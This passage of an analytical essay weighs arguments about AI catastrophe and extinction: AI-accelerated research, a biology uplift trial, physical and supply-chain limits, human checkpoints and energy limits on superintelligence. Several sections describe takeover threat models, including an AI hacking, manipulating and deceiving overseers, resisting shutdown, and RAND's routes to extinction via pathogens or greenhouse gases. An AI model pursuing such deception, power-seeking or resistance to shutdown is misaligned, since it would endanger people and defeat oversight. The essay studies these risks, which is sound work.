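OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A second report with the same title, published in November, estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

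The agents' success rate averaged 46% but varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent working alone, with a 46% chance of success at each task, would complete a project of five such tasks about 2% of the time. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

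The evidence from Anthropic is more dramatic and harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company information. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR was itself unsure of that judgement and said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

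Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the next major advance takes six months, and that each advance makes AI good enough at research to halve the time to the one after. The following advances then take three months, one and a half months and so on, and the total never exceeds twelve months, however many advances there are. If the speed-up instead stops at a factor of two, there is no explosion, though ten years of progress still takes only five.

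Which of these is closer to the truth depends on what slows research down once code takes little effort to write. Experiments need chips and time, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. METR found models weakest at this kind of judgement. OpenAI expects such bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind its measures of code and experiments. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate led all of them to forecast that AI systems would probably become better researchers than the best human teams in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows the work.

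AI already does part of the work of improving AI, so Newport's description of self-improvement as a mere rhetorical device is out of date. His prediction that the process will not reach superintelligence soon has not been refuted, but it now depends on the bottlenecks continuing to limit progress, and he has not shown that they will.

### Help with biological weapons

General ability is a poor measure of danger. Some difficult skills, such as proving theorems in number theory, are harmless, and a model far short of superintelligence might still help somebody kill more than fifty people. Biology is the clearest example, because models have done very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and misuse could at worst cause an epidemic.

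Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models in this trial lacked their usual safety filters. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with a type of virus not known to cause disease.

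The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is the best evidence for the sceptics on biological misuse, and it is a reason not to assume that a model with high test scores would enable someone to make a weapon. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that beginners mostly needed to watch skilled people carry out the techniques.

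So few people succeeded, however, that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with the models to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

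The trial is also a poor guide to later models. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models gave them wrong answers, and better models should make fewer mistakes. Better models may do much less to improve a beginner's manual skills. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and they did not test experts, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not require participants to complete the whole process from start to finish.

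The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped pay for the trial. If the companies had hoped for alarming publicity, the results did not provide it.

For newer models, the public has to rely mainly on system cards, in which companies describe their tests of a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help with existing kinds of weapon. In November the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A company that wanted its product to look as dangerous as possible would have been tempted to say that the model had crossed it, though Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stay below a threshold that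 would bring stricter safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Laboratory trials measure the danger more directly, but they are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the companies had released successors to the models tested.

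## The argument that intelligence alone cannot overcome physical obstacles

Most beginners in the Boston laboratory trial failed to finish the core tasks even with advice from AI models. Some critics expect a superintelligence to face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could out-think everyone alive, but deny that this would let it defeat the people who run the mines, factories, ships and power stations.

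### Whether better thinking brings physical power

Mueller, the Georgia Tech professor who thinks programmers can correct AI's faults, also has an argument for people who doubt they can. The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, says his paper attacks three fallacies, including the belief that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Finding the best route for a cargo ship doesn't give a computer ownership of the ship or the means to load it and get it into port.

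People can still worry about AI without believing it would have unlimited control. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, sets out Bostrom's standard account of how an AI could turn intelligence into power. The AI does research on building better AI, hacks into software around the world, manipulates people and quickly makes a great deal of money, which it can use to hire people to do physical work.

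Heads of government also change the physical world mostly by directing other people. But their orders work because officials and armies already obey them. A machine that held no office would have to pay, trick or threaten people, and anyone it approached might report it. The real disagreement between the two sides is about how many people such a machine would need, for how long, and whether somebody would stop it first.

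The Stuxnet worm provides some evidence for each side. It was software, and it destroyed Iranian centrifuges that its developers never touched. However, they reportedly practised on real centrifuges first, because they could not work out by calculation alone how the machines would break.

Mueller's objection is a good one against stories in which a superintelligence can do whatever it likes from the first day and drives humans extinct soon after it appears. It is much weaker against the claim that AI could ever cause extinction, because he sets no limit on what a machine could achieve given decades. It also does not rule out catastrophe, which would take far less than unlimited power.

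### Moving material and making parts

Kaveh's *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) is more specific about the obstacles. It criticizes people who predict extinction for spending tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how AI would kill people. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible and does not oppose efforts to understand AI better before developing it much further.

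Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining people are in its way. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes the next passage, in which the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

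Kaveh thinks such stories treat the world like a chessboard. A stronger chess player will beat you even if you can't predict their moves, because both players can see the whole board and moving a piece takes no effort. In the real world, a planner has to discover facts that nobody knows yet and wait for things to arrive. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and Kaveh considers it impossible to prepare a synchronised worldwide attack without being caught.

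How long construction takes depends on how fast the factories can multiply. Suppose the machines start with a thousandth of the industry they need. They must double it ten times, which takes ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. Better designs could shorten the doubling time, but transporting ore and setting concrete would still take time. Kaveh's case is therefore much stronger against the machines finishing by 2030 than against their ever finishing, because even slow construction would eventually be completed if nobody stopped it.

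Killing people with a virus requires moving less material than building the factories does. A virus copies itself and infected people carry it, which is how Covid-19 reached nearly every country within months. The factories in *AI 2027* are not secret, since people trust Consensus-1 and their governments let it build them. Kaveh's doubts about coordination apply better to the rest of the plan, in which a dozen untested pathogens must all go unnoticed until the spray reaches almost everyone at once.

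Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the same passage on opposite grounds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He supposes that technology advances that fast and asks why only the attacker should benefit. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, so he finds it implausible that by mid-2030 people would still lack a wearable device that makes and injects treatments as infections arrive. His biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules).

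Buterin also expects a robot economy to make far more goods locally, without global supply chains, so he and Kaveh cannot both be right about the pace of manufacturing. Their objections together still challenge the scenario either way, because if manufacturing stays slow, the AI cannot build what it needs by 2030, and if manufacturing speeds up, the defenders can build things too. The defenders can do so only if people still control a good share of the factories, and by that point in *AI 2027* they control very little.

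Kaveh's argument from logistics therefore counts heavily against extinction by 2030, only a little against extinction ever, and hardly at all against catastrophe. Some of the most alarming short-term forecasts are about harm in general rather than extinction. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 estimated a chance of "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would stop people going about life normally within a year. That figure covers death and enslavement, but also the side effects of major wars or released bioweapons.

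George Hotz, who used to believe that AI would suddenly improve itself and take over, has learned about practical obstacles by running comma, a company that sells a hardware product about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he mocks the ocean data centre in a later scenario. He writes that suppliers send the wrong part, the part fails after twenty minutes, or a chip warps in the oven that solders it to the board. He adds that a boat from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months. Because people are "barely in the loop" in chipmaking, he argues, replacing them with faster thinkers would save almost no time.

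Hotz is right that thinking cannot make the boat go faster, but a better designer may need fewer trips. The table illustrates this with an imaginary product that goes through several rounds of design and testing. The three-month manufacturing time is the only figure taken from Hotz.

| Designer | Rounds | Thinking per round | Manufacturing per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 5 | 1 month | 3 months | 20 months |
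| Machine that thinks instantly but makes as many mistakes | 5 | none | 3 months | 15 months |
| Machine that thinks instantly and makes fewer mistakes | 2 | none | 3 months | 6 months |

Speed alone saves a quarter of the time here, and better judgement saves most of the rest. With enough money, the machine could also test several designs at once and pay for air freight, as Hotz mentions. But each round would still take at least three months, and the machine will need several rounds whenever the answer depends on facts it cannot work out by thinking.

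Hotz's evidence counts against extinction within weeks or months of a breakthrough. He does not argue that extinction will never happen, since he thinks machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run. His evidence also gives little reason to rule out a catastrophe. Hotz wants everyone to have an AI that runs on the owner's computer and never refuses a request, even a criminal one, and a person with such an AI could do the physical work that the software cannot.

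### An AI that needs people

An AI that attacked humanity would depend on the same supply chains that slow its attack. AI Impacts, a research project co-founded by Katja Grace, has published an argument that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few firms can perform each step, and much of their engineers' knowledge is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship.

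The article considers four replies:

- The AI could work out how to do all this itself. But it would be staking its survival on skills it had never tried.
- It could try them first. But people would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than to notice that it was deceiving them about its aims.
- It could enslave or persuade the necessary workers until it had learned their skills. But they are numerous and live all over the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small, chosen group.
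- It might not care whether it survived. But then it would also have less reason to seek power, because the usual argument for expecting an AI to do so assumes long-term goals.

One commenter on the article agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. The commenter also complained that the article lacks the perspective of an AI trying to solve the problem, and so leaves out obvious partial solutions.

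An AI could partly solve this problem by needing fewer processors, so the lifetime of a chip doesn't by itself determine how long it would have to learn to make new ones. Suppose processors fail at random after six years on average. About 3.6% of them would still work after twenty years, and an AI that could manage with 1% of the world's stock would have more than 25 years. This estimate is generous, because real processors might fail closer together and power stations would need attention much sooner.

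An AI's dependence on human labor would also protect fewer people than the argument implies. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because people are as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to human life. Yet people depend on plants and still clear forests, because they don't need every tree. An AI that relied on miners, engineers and the farmers who feed them would have a selfish reason to keep those people working, but not to leave them free or to spare everyone else.

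An AI could also miscalculate. Governments have started wars that destroyed them, and an AI might wrongly conclude that its robots were ready. AI Impacts itself points out that people sometimes commit murder-suicide. The argument does not apply to misuse, because a person who releases a pathogen with an AI's help may not care what happens to the power grid afterwards.

Dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI with long-term goals would deliberately cause human extinction soon. It gives little reason to doubt that extinction could happen later, once machines can maintain themselves. It is also no reason to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, or take permanent control and keep people alive to work for it, which would also be an existential disaster.

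### Stages at which people could step in

Richards and colleagues argue that people may see the change coming if an AI has to replace human workers before it can do without them. They expect it to take a long time to fully automate the mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data-centre construction the AI would need, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. Each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to reconsider.

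They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, changing the atmosphere, and are thought to have helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than any plant. They say one species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment, and that AI is not currently doing any of these to people.

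Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, combining the essay with remarks by others such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people would decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down once it became a threat.
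3. At any checkpoint they reach, people have an opportunity to step in.
4. So people are able to prevent an existential threat from superintelligence.

The conclusion is about what people could do, and they might not do it. A company that makes money from each newly automated factory has a reason to carry on.

Most of these checkpoints come after the superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues think that is too late. They argue that such a system could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people, break into military networks without anyone granting it access, and prepare for attempts to switch it off. They infer these powers largely from the definition of a superintelligence, which covers planning and persuasion as well as calculation. That will not satisfy Kaveh, who accepts that machines could surpass the best humans but denies that they could overcome physical limits.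 A very persuasive machine could more easily get a bank transfer approved than get a continent's worth of factories built.

Richards and colleagues anticipate the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it. They suggest teaching people about AI and developing software against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords. The comparison is not very reassuring, because phishing still works despite years of training. A phishing attacker, however, needs only one employee to make a mistake, while getting a power station built would require fooling a great many people for years.

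Swoboda and colleagues have more hope for the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, although it works only if people recognise what they are about to build and agree not to build it. Models can develop abilities that nobody trained them for, as Claude Mythos did with hacking. But Anthropic noticed that skill in time to hold the model back, which is how a checkpoint should work.

Getting companies to agree on a pause has been harder. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 improve the record a little, but each company paused only its own work, and neither pause bound competitors.

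The checkpoints make sudden extinction in the near future less likely. They make eventual extinction less likely only if people keep choosing to use them, and the argument gives no reason to expect that. They do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, as Richards and colleagues accept. They write that AI could be implicated in the deaths of "potentially even millions" of people, and that flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely to cause this than a superintelligence.

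### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The arguments so far are that AI would find it difficult to cause human extinction, but they include no estimate of how difficult. A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to assess this. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would survive it.

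They examined three routes to human extinction. Nuclear war seemed the least likely to cause it, even if an AI could launch all 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries hold. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic but expects some people would survive and could rebuild the species.

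Disease was more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving fewer than 4,000 would require killing 99.99995%. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them rapidly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

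The third route was climate change. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could retreat as far as the poles. But industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

Hiding production on that scale would be very hard. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned chemical used in insulating foam, and within a year traced much of it to eastern China. The quantity in RAND's scenario is more than ten thousand times as large. But noticing the gas would not stop its production if the AI already controlled the factories.

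By any of the three routes, RAND found, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on after society collapsed and nobody was left to maintain it.

The attempt would fail without all four, so the team ruled out accidental extinction by these routes. But it could not rule out that someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could cause it. This is a much weaker claim than his team's hypothesis, because the team could not rule out two of the three routes. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits, and recommends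 fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three RAND considered. This is fair, but a sceptic cannot test it, and the reply does not describe a fourth method in the same detail.

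Its better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A reader replied that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques for killing everyone.

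The Dutch comparison also leaves out most of the force involved. Germany had an army in the country and had threatened to bomb Utrecht next, so the death toll is a poor measure of the power Germany needed. An AI would need some equivalent force, and the obstacles Kaveh and Hotz describe would apply to getting it too. The Dutch regained their freedom five years later because of allied armies outside the country, but an AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies.

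RAND's findings are strong evidence against AI causing extinction soon, because no existing AI has the four abilities. They also suggest that extinction would be difficult to cause at any time, though they don't rule it out. But they support concern about catastrophes short of extinction. The Observatory notes that the full report treats as serious the risks that AI might set off nuclear weapons by deceiving the people authorised to use them or by gaining unauthorised control of the systems. The report also describes it as plausible that various human groups could one day carry out an attack with a novel pathogen.

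## The argument that superintelligence would need more energy than exists

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that nobody could run a superintelligence, because its computers would draw more power than any country can generate. If they are right, a shortage of power alone would prevent a takeover, without anyone having to notice a problem or switch anything off. Slow factories and scarce materials, by contrast, would limit what a superintelligence could do only after somebody had built one.

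In a preprint, Stiefel and Coggan called energy a "hard limit" that would prevent superintelligence. In the published version, they make the milder claim that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of computer. The paper is a Perspective, a format for arguing a position, and they invite readers to replace their assumptions with better ones.

### The equation and its largest number

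Their equation multiplies four quantities:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and E(ASI) is the power it would draw.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E(brain) | Power that one human brain uses | 12 watts |
| f | How many times more power a computer needs for the same thinking | 2.7 × 10^13 (27 trillion) |
| G | Number of human brains to outdo | 8 billion |
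| s | How far to outdo them | 3 |

The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Stiefel and Coggan also try a much more generous assumption, that the machine has to outdo only one person. It would then need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times the United States' generating capacity in 2022, which was about 1.2 × 10^12 watts.

The value of s comes from chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. It makes little difference beside f, which accounts for nearly all of the one-person result. Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, down to the molecules inside its cells. They reasoned as follows:

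1. Simulating 10 million neurons of mouse cortex took 270 kilowatts.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts (2.7 billion watts).
3. Compared with the brain's 12 watts, that makes the computer 9 × 10^8 times less efficient.
4. The simulation needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, which is about 30,000 times too slow. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 2.7 × 10^13.

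The third step contains a mistake. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the published figure, so f should be about 6.75 × 10^12. The correction doesn't change the argument's conclusion, because outdoing one person would still take 200 times the American capacity. Stiefel and Coggan also think their figure is too low, because the simulation left out much of what happens in a brain, including how its connections change as it learns.

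Coggan still defends the equation, but a little more cautiously. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat that imitating a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces, but add that this estimate depends on what is currently known about the brain's computations.

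### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

The argument depends on the premise that a computer must do as much computing as a brain to be as intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan defend this premise by comparing a car with an ox, which are very different but must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. But moving the cart corresponds to solving a problem, and the operations performed along the way are more like fuel. Two engines can burn very different amounts of fuel to pull the same cart, so two machines could perform very different numbers of operations to solve the same problem.

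A detailed simulation of a brain uses a great deal of energy. The Swiss supercomputer was calculating how currents and molecules behave inside cells, which the cells themselves don't have to calculate. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would also take a large computer, but that doesn't mean adding two numbers requires one.

At the speed Stiefel and Coggan report, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take about 4.4 × 10^23 operations a second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, estimated that a 20-watt brain can perform at most about 10^22 irreversible operations a second. That limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The simulation would therefore need dozens of times more operations than the brain could physically carry out, even if each of the brain's operations erased only one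 bit. The comparison is rough, because supercomputers run below their rated speed in practice, but it suggests that most of the simulated operations are not part of the brain's own thinking.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's exact structure. They say that leaving out the precise biology might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000, which would reduce the problem without solving it. For a single mind, however, that saving comes close to solving it. A thousandth of 9.7 × 10^14 watts is slightly less than US generating capacity, and about a fifth of that capacity once the division is corrected. Such a mind would be absurdly expensive to run, but it would not need more power than exists.

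A computer can save more energy by not imitating neurons at all. Sandberg gives the example of adding a thousand numbers, which takes a person an hour and a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Language is a harder test. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that people and language models use per word. At 200 spoken words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word (a joule is one watt for one second). Most of the twelve models in the comparison, running on ordinary AI chips, used less.

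The models' advantage depends on conditions that the brain doesn't need. A chip is this efficient only when it answers many users at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model's weights from memory. The figure also leaves out the energy used in training and treats all words as equally good. Stiefel and Coggan would object that producing text is a limited skill, and that only a machine with the highest human abilities counts. But Claude did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without needing several hundred times America's power output. Defenders of the equation, like Newport, could still answer that mathematics is an unusually favourable case.

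### The same sum with a smaller estimate

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to answer the question in its title. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signals in just enough detail to do the brain's tasks. A brain may have 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal about once a second, so counting one operation per signal gives 10^15 operations a second. Another method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already roughly imitate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

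Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about that many operations a second and draws 700 watts. Dividing 700 by 12 gives an f of about 58 instead of 27 trillion. If the margin of three is kept, the equation gives about 2 kilowatts for one mind, roughly what an electric kettle uses. A million such minds would need 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, and eight billion would need 17 terawatts (17 trillion watts).

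Newer chips explain only a small part of this change. The H100 performs about 260 times as many operations per joule as the Swiss supercomputer did, though with less precise arithmetic. The rest comes from assuming that a mind needs about 440 million times fewer operations.

That assumption could easily be wrong. Carlsmith calls the science "very far from settled", says he is not a neuroscientist, and warns that the experts who talked to him may have leaned towards low figures. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic the following year, suggested some of the arguments that prompted the investigation, though Carlsmith says the conclusions are his own. The table repeats the calculation for other values Carlsmith discusses.

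| Operations a second to match one brain | One mind | A million minds | Eight billion minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, the bottom of the range he finds plausible | 21 watts | 21 megawatts | 0.17 terawatts |
| 10^15, more likely than not enough | 2.1 kilowatts | 2.1 gigawatts | 17 terawatts |
| 10^17, the top of that range | 210 kilowatts | 210 gigawatts | 1,700 terawatts |
| 10^21, which he thinks is very probably enough | 2.1 gigawatts | 2,100 terawatts | 17 million terawatts |

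American generating capacity was 1.2 terawatts, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts humanity's total energy use at about 20 terawatts. So if a superintelligence had to match everyone alive, Stiefel and Coggan would be right about today's chips, even on Carlsmith's figure. Their conclusion fails in the second row only because a superintelligence probably doesn't have to match everyone. Most of the world's eight billion people are not working on the same problem. All the world's chess players together could not beat the best chess program, which runs on a laptop. A million minds, each somewhat better than a person, would outnumber the staff of any research institution, and the 2 gigawatts they would need is less than 0.2% of American capacity.

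Published estimates of the brain's speed disagree widely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while Sharma prefers 10^16. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives 10^18, which would raise the power for a million minds to 2.1 terawatts, more than the United States can generate. The brain model in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range from about 10^17 to 6 × 10^18. The true speed also affects how an AI could take over. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concedes that a scenario in which an AI operates robots remotely "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips. At 700 watts a chip, that would be 7 megawatts per robot.

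Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as any of the 170 AI chips he surveyed can hold. If a machine needed that much memory to match one person, it would need at least 200 chips, which would draw 140 kilowatts even at 700 watts each. Identical copies of a mind could share much of this memory, as users of a chatbot already share its weights, so each mind would need less memory and power as the number of copies rose.

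The reworked equation also covers only running a finished mind, not training it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition model whose training took about a billion times as much computing as classifying one picture. He stresses that suitable software may be very hard to create, and that having enough hardware doesn't mean human-level AI is near. The margin of three is no more secure in this version than in the original, because nobody knows how much smarter a mind would become with three times the computing.

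Some of the errors instead overstate the power needed. *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics* (2025) gives a figure for a version of the H100 that uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which many AI programs use. At that rate, 10^15 operations a second would take about 120 watts instead of 700.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can. Dettmers argues that chips are nearly as good as they will ever be, and that each further improvement in AI will cost far more than the one before. He doesn't claim that a mind would need more power than exists.

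His starting point is that a computer must move data as well as calculate with it. Smaller transistors have made the circuits that calculate take so little space that memory now fills almost all of a chip's area, and a chip that calculated much faster would just be idle until data arrived. Hennessy's figures in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* support him. Fetching data from memory outside the chip takes more than a thousand times as much energy as multiplying two 16-bit numbers.

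Dettmers writes that the performance AI chips deliver for their cost peaked around 2018. Manufacturers have since relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and shorter numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers lets a chip do more calculations for the same energy, but there are few bits left to remove. He expects the gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thinks AI companies have "maybe one, maybe two more years" of improvement through scale. He argues that a superintelligence could not escape these limits by redesigning its own hardware, because engineers have already found designs close to the physical optimum.

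He considers AI useful and advises people to have AI agents write most of their code and prose. He later disclosed that an AI model wrote more than 95% of the essay's text from his spoken notes. His definition of AGI includes physical work, so an AI that could do everything else would not count, however dangerous it was.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied a week later. He is also a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so benefits if customers expect more progress. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' calculating capacity, and finished models often use less than 10%. Better software could recover some of the rest, and developers had only begun to train models with 4-bit numbers. Fu added that the models people were judging were trained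 on older chips, so they were weak evidence of what the newest and largest clusters could produce.

Fu is right that there was room to improve, but some of that improvement may be impossible. The data movement Dettmers describes helps to explain why the chips are idle, and software can only partly fix that. Any gain is also limited, since a chip used at 20% of capacity can become at most five times as productive. Fu's figures also weaken the optimistic estimate above. If a finished model used only 5% of a chip's capacity, a mind that needed 10^15 operations a second would occupy 20 chips, and the estimate for a million minds would rise from 2 gigawatts to about 42.

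The two men disagreed less about what AI could already do. In their January debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said agents could now help write even the specialised programs that control AI chips, his own field, and Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

The hardware of 2026 partly supports Dettmers's argument. Sharma finds that Nvidia's new Rubin chip does not clearly perform more operations per joule than its predecessor, Blackwell, because each Rubin chip draws about twice the power. Nvidia's claimed efficiency gains come from faster memory and better connections across a rack of chips, which is where Dettmers expected the last improvements. Developers also adopted numbers with fewer bits, as Fu had hoped. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 Pro model in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit form.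 But 4-bit numbers were last on Dettmers's list of one-time improvements.

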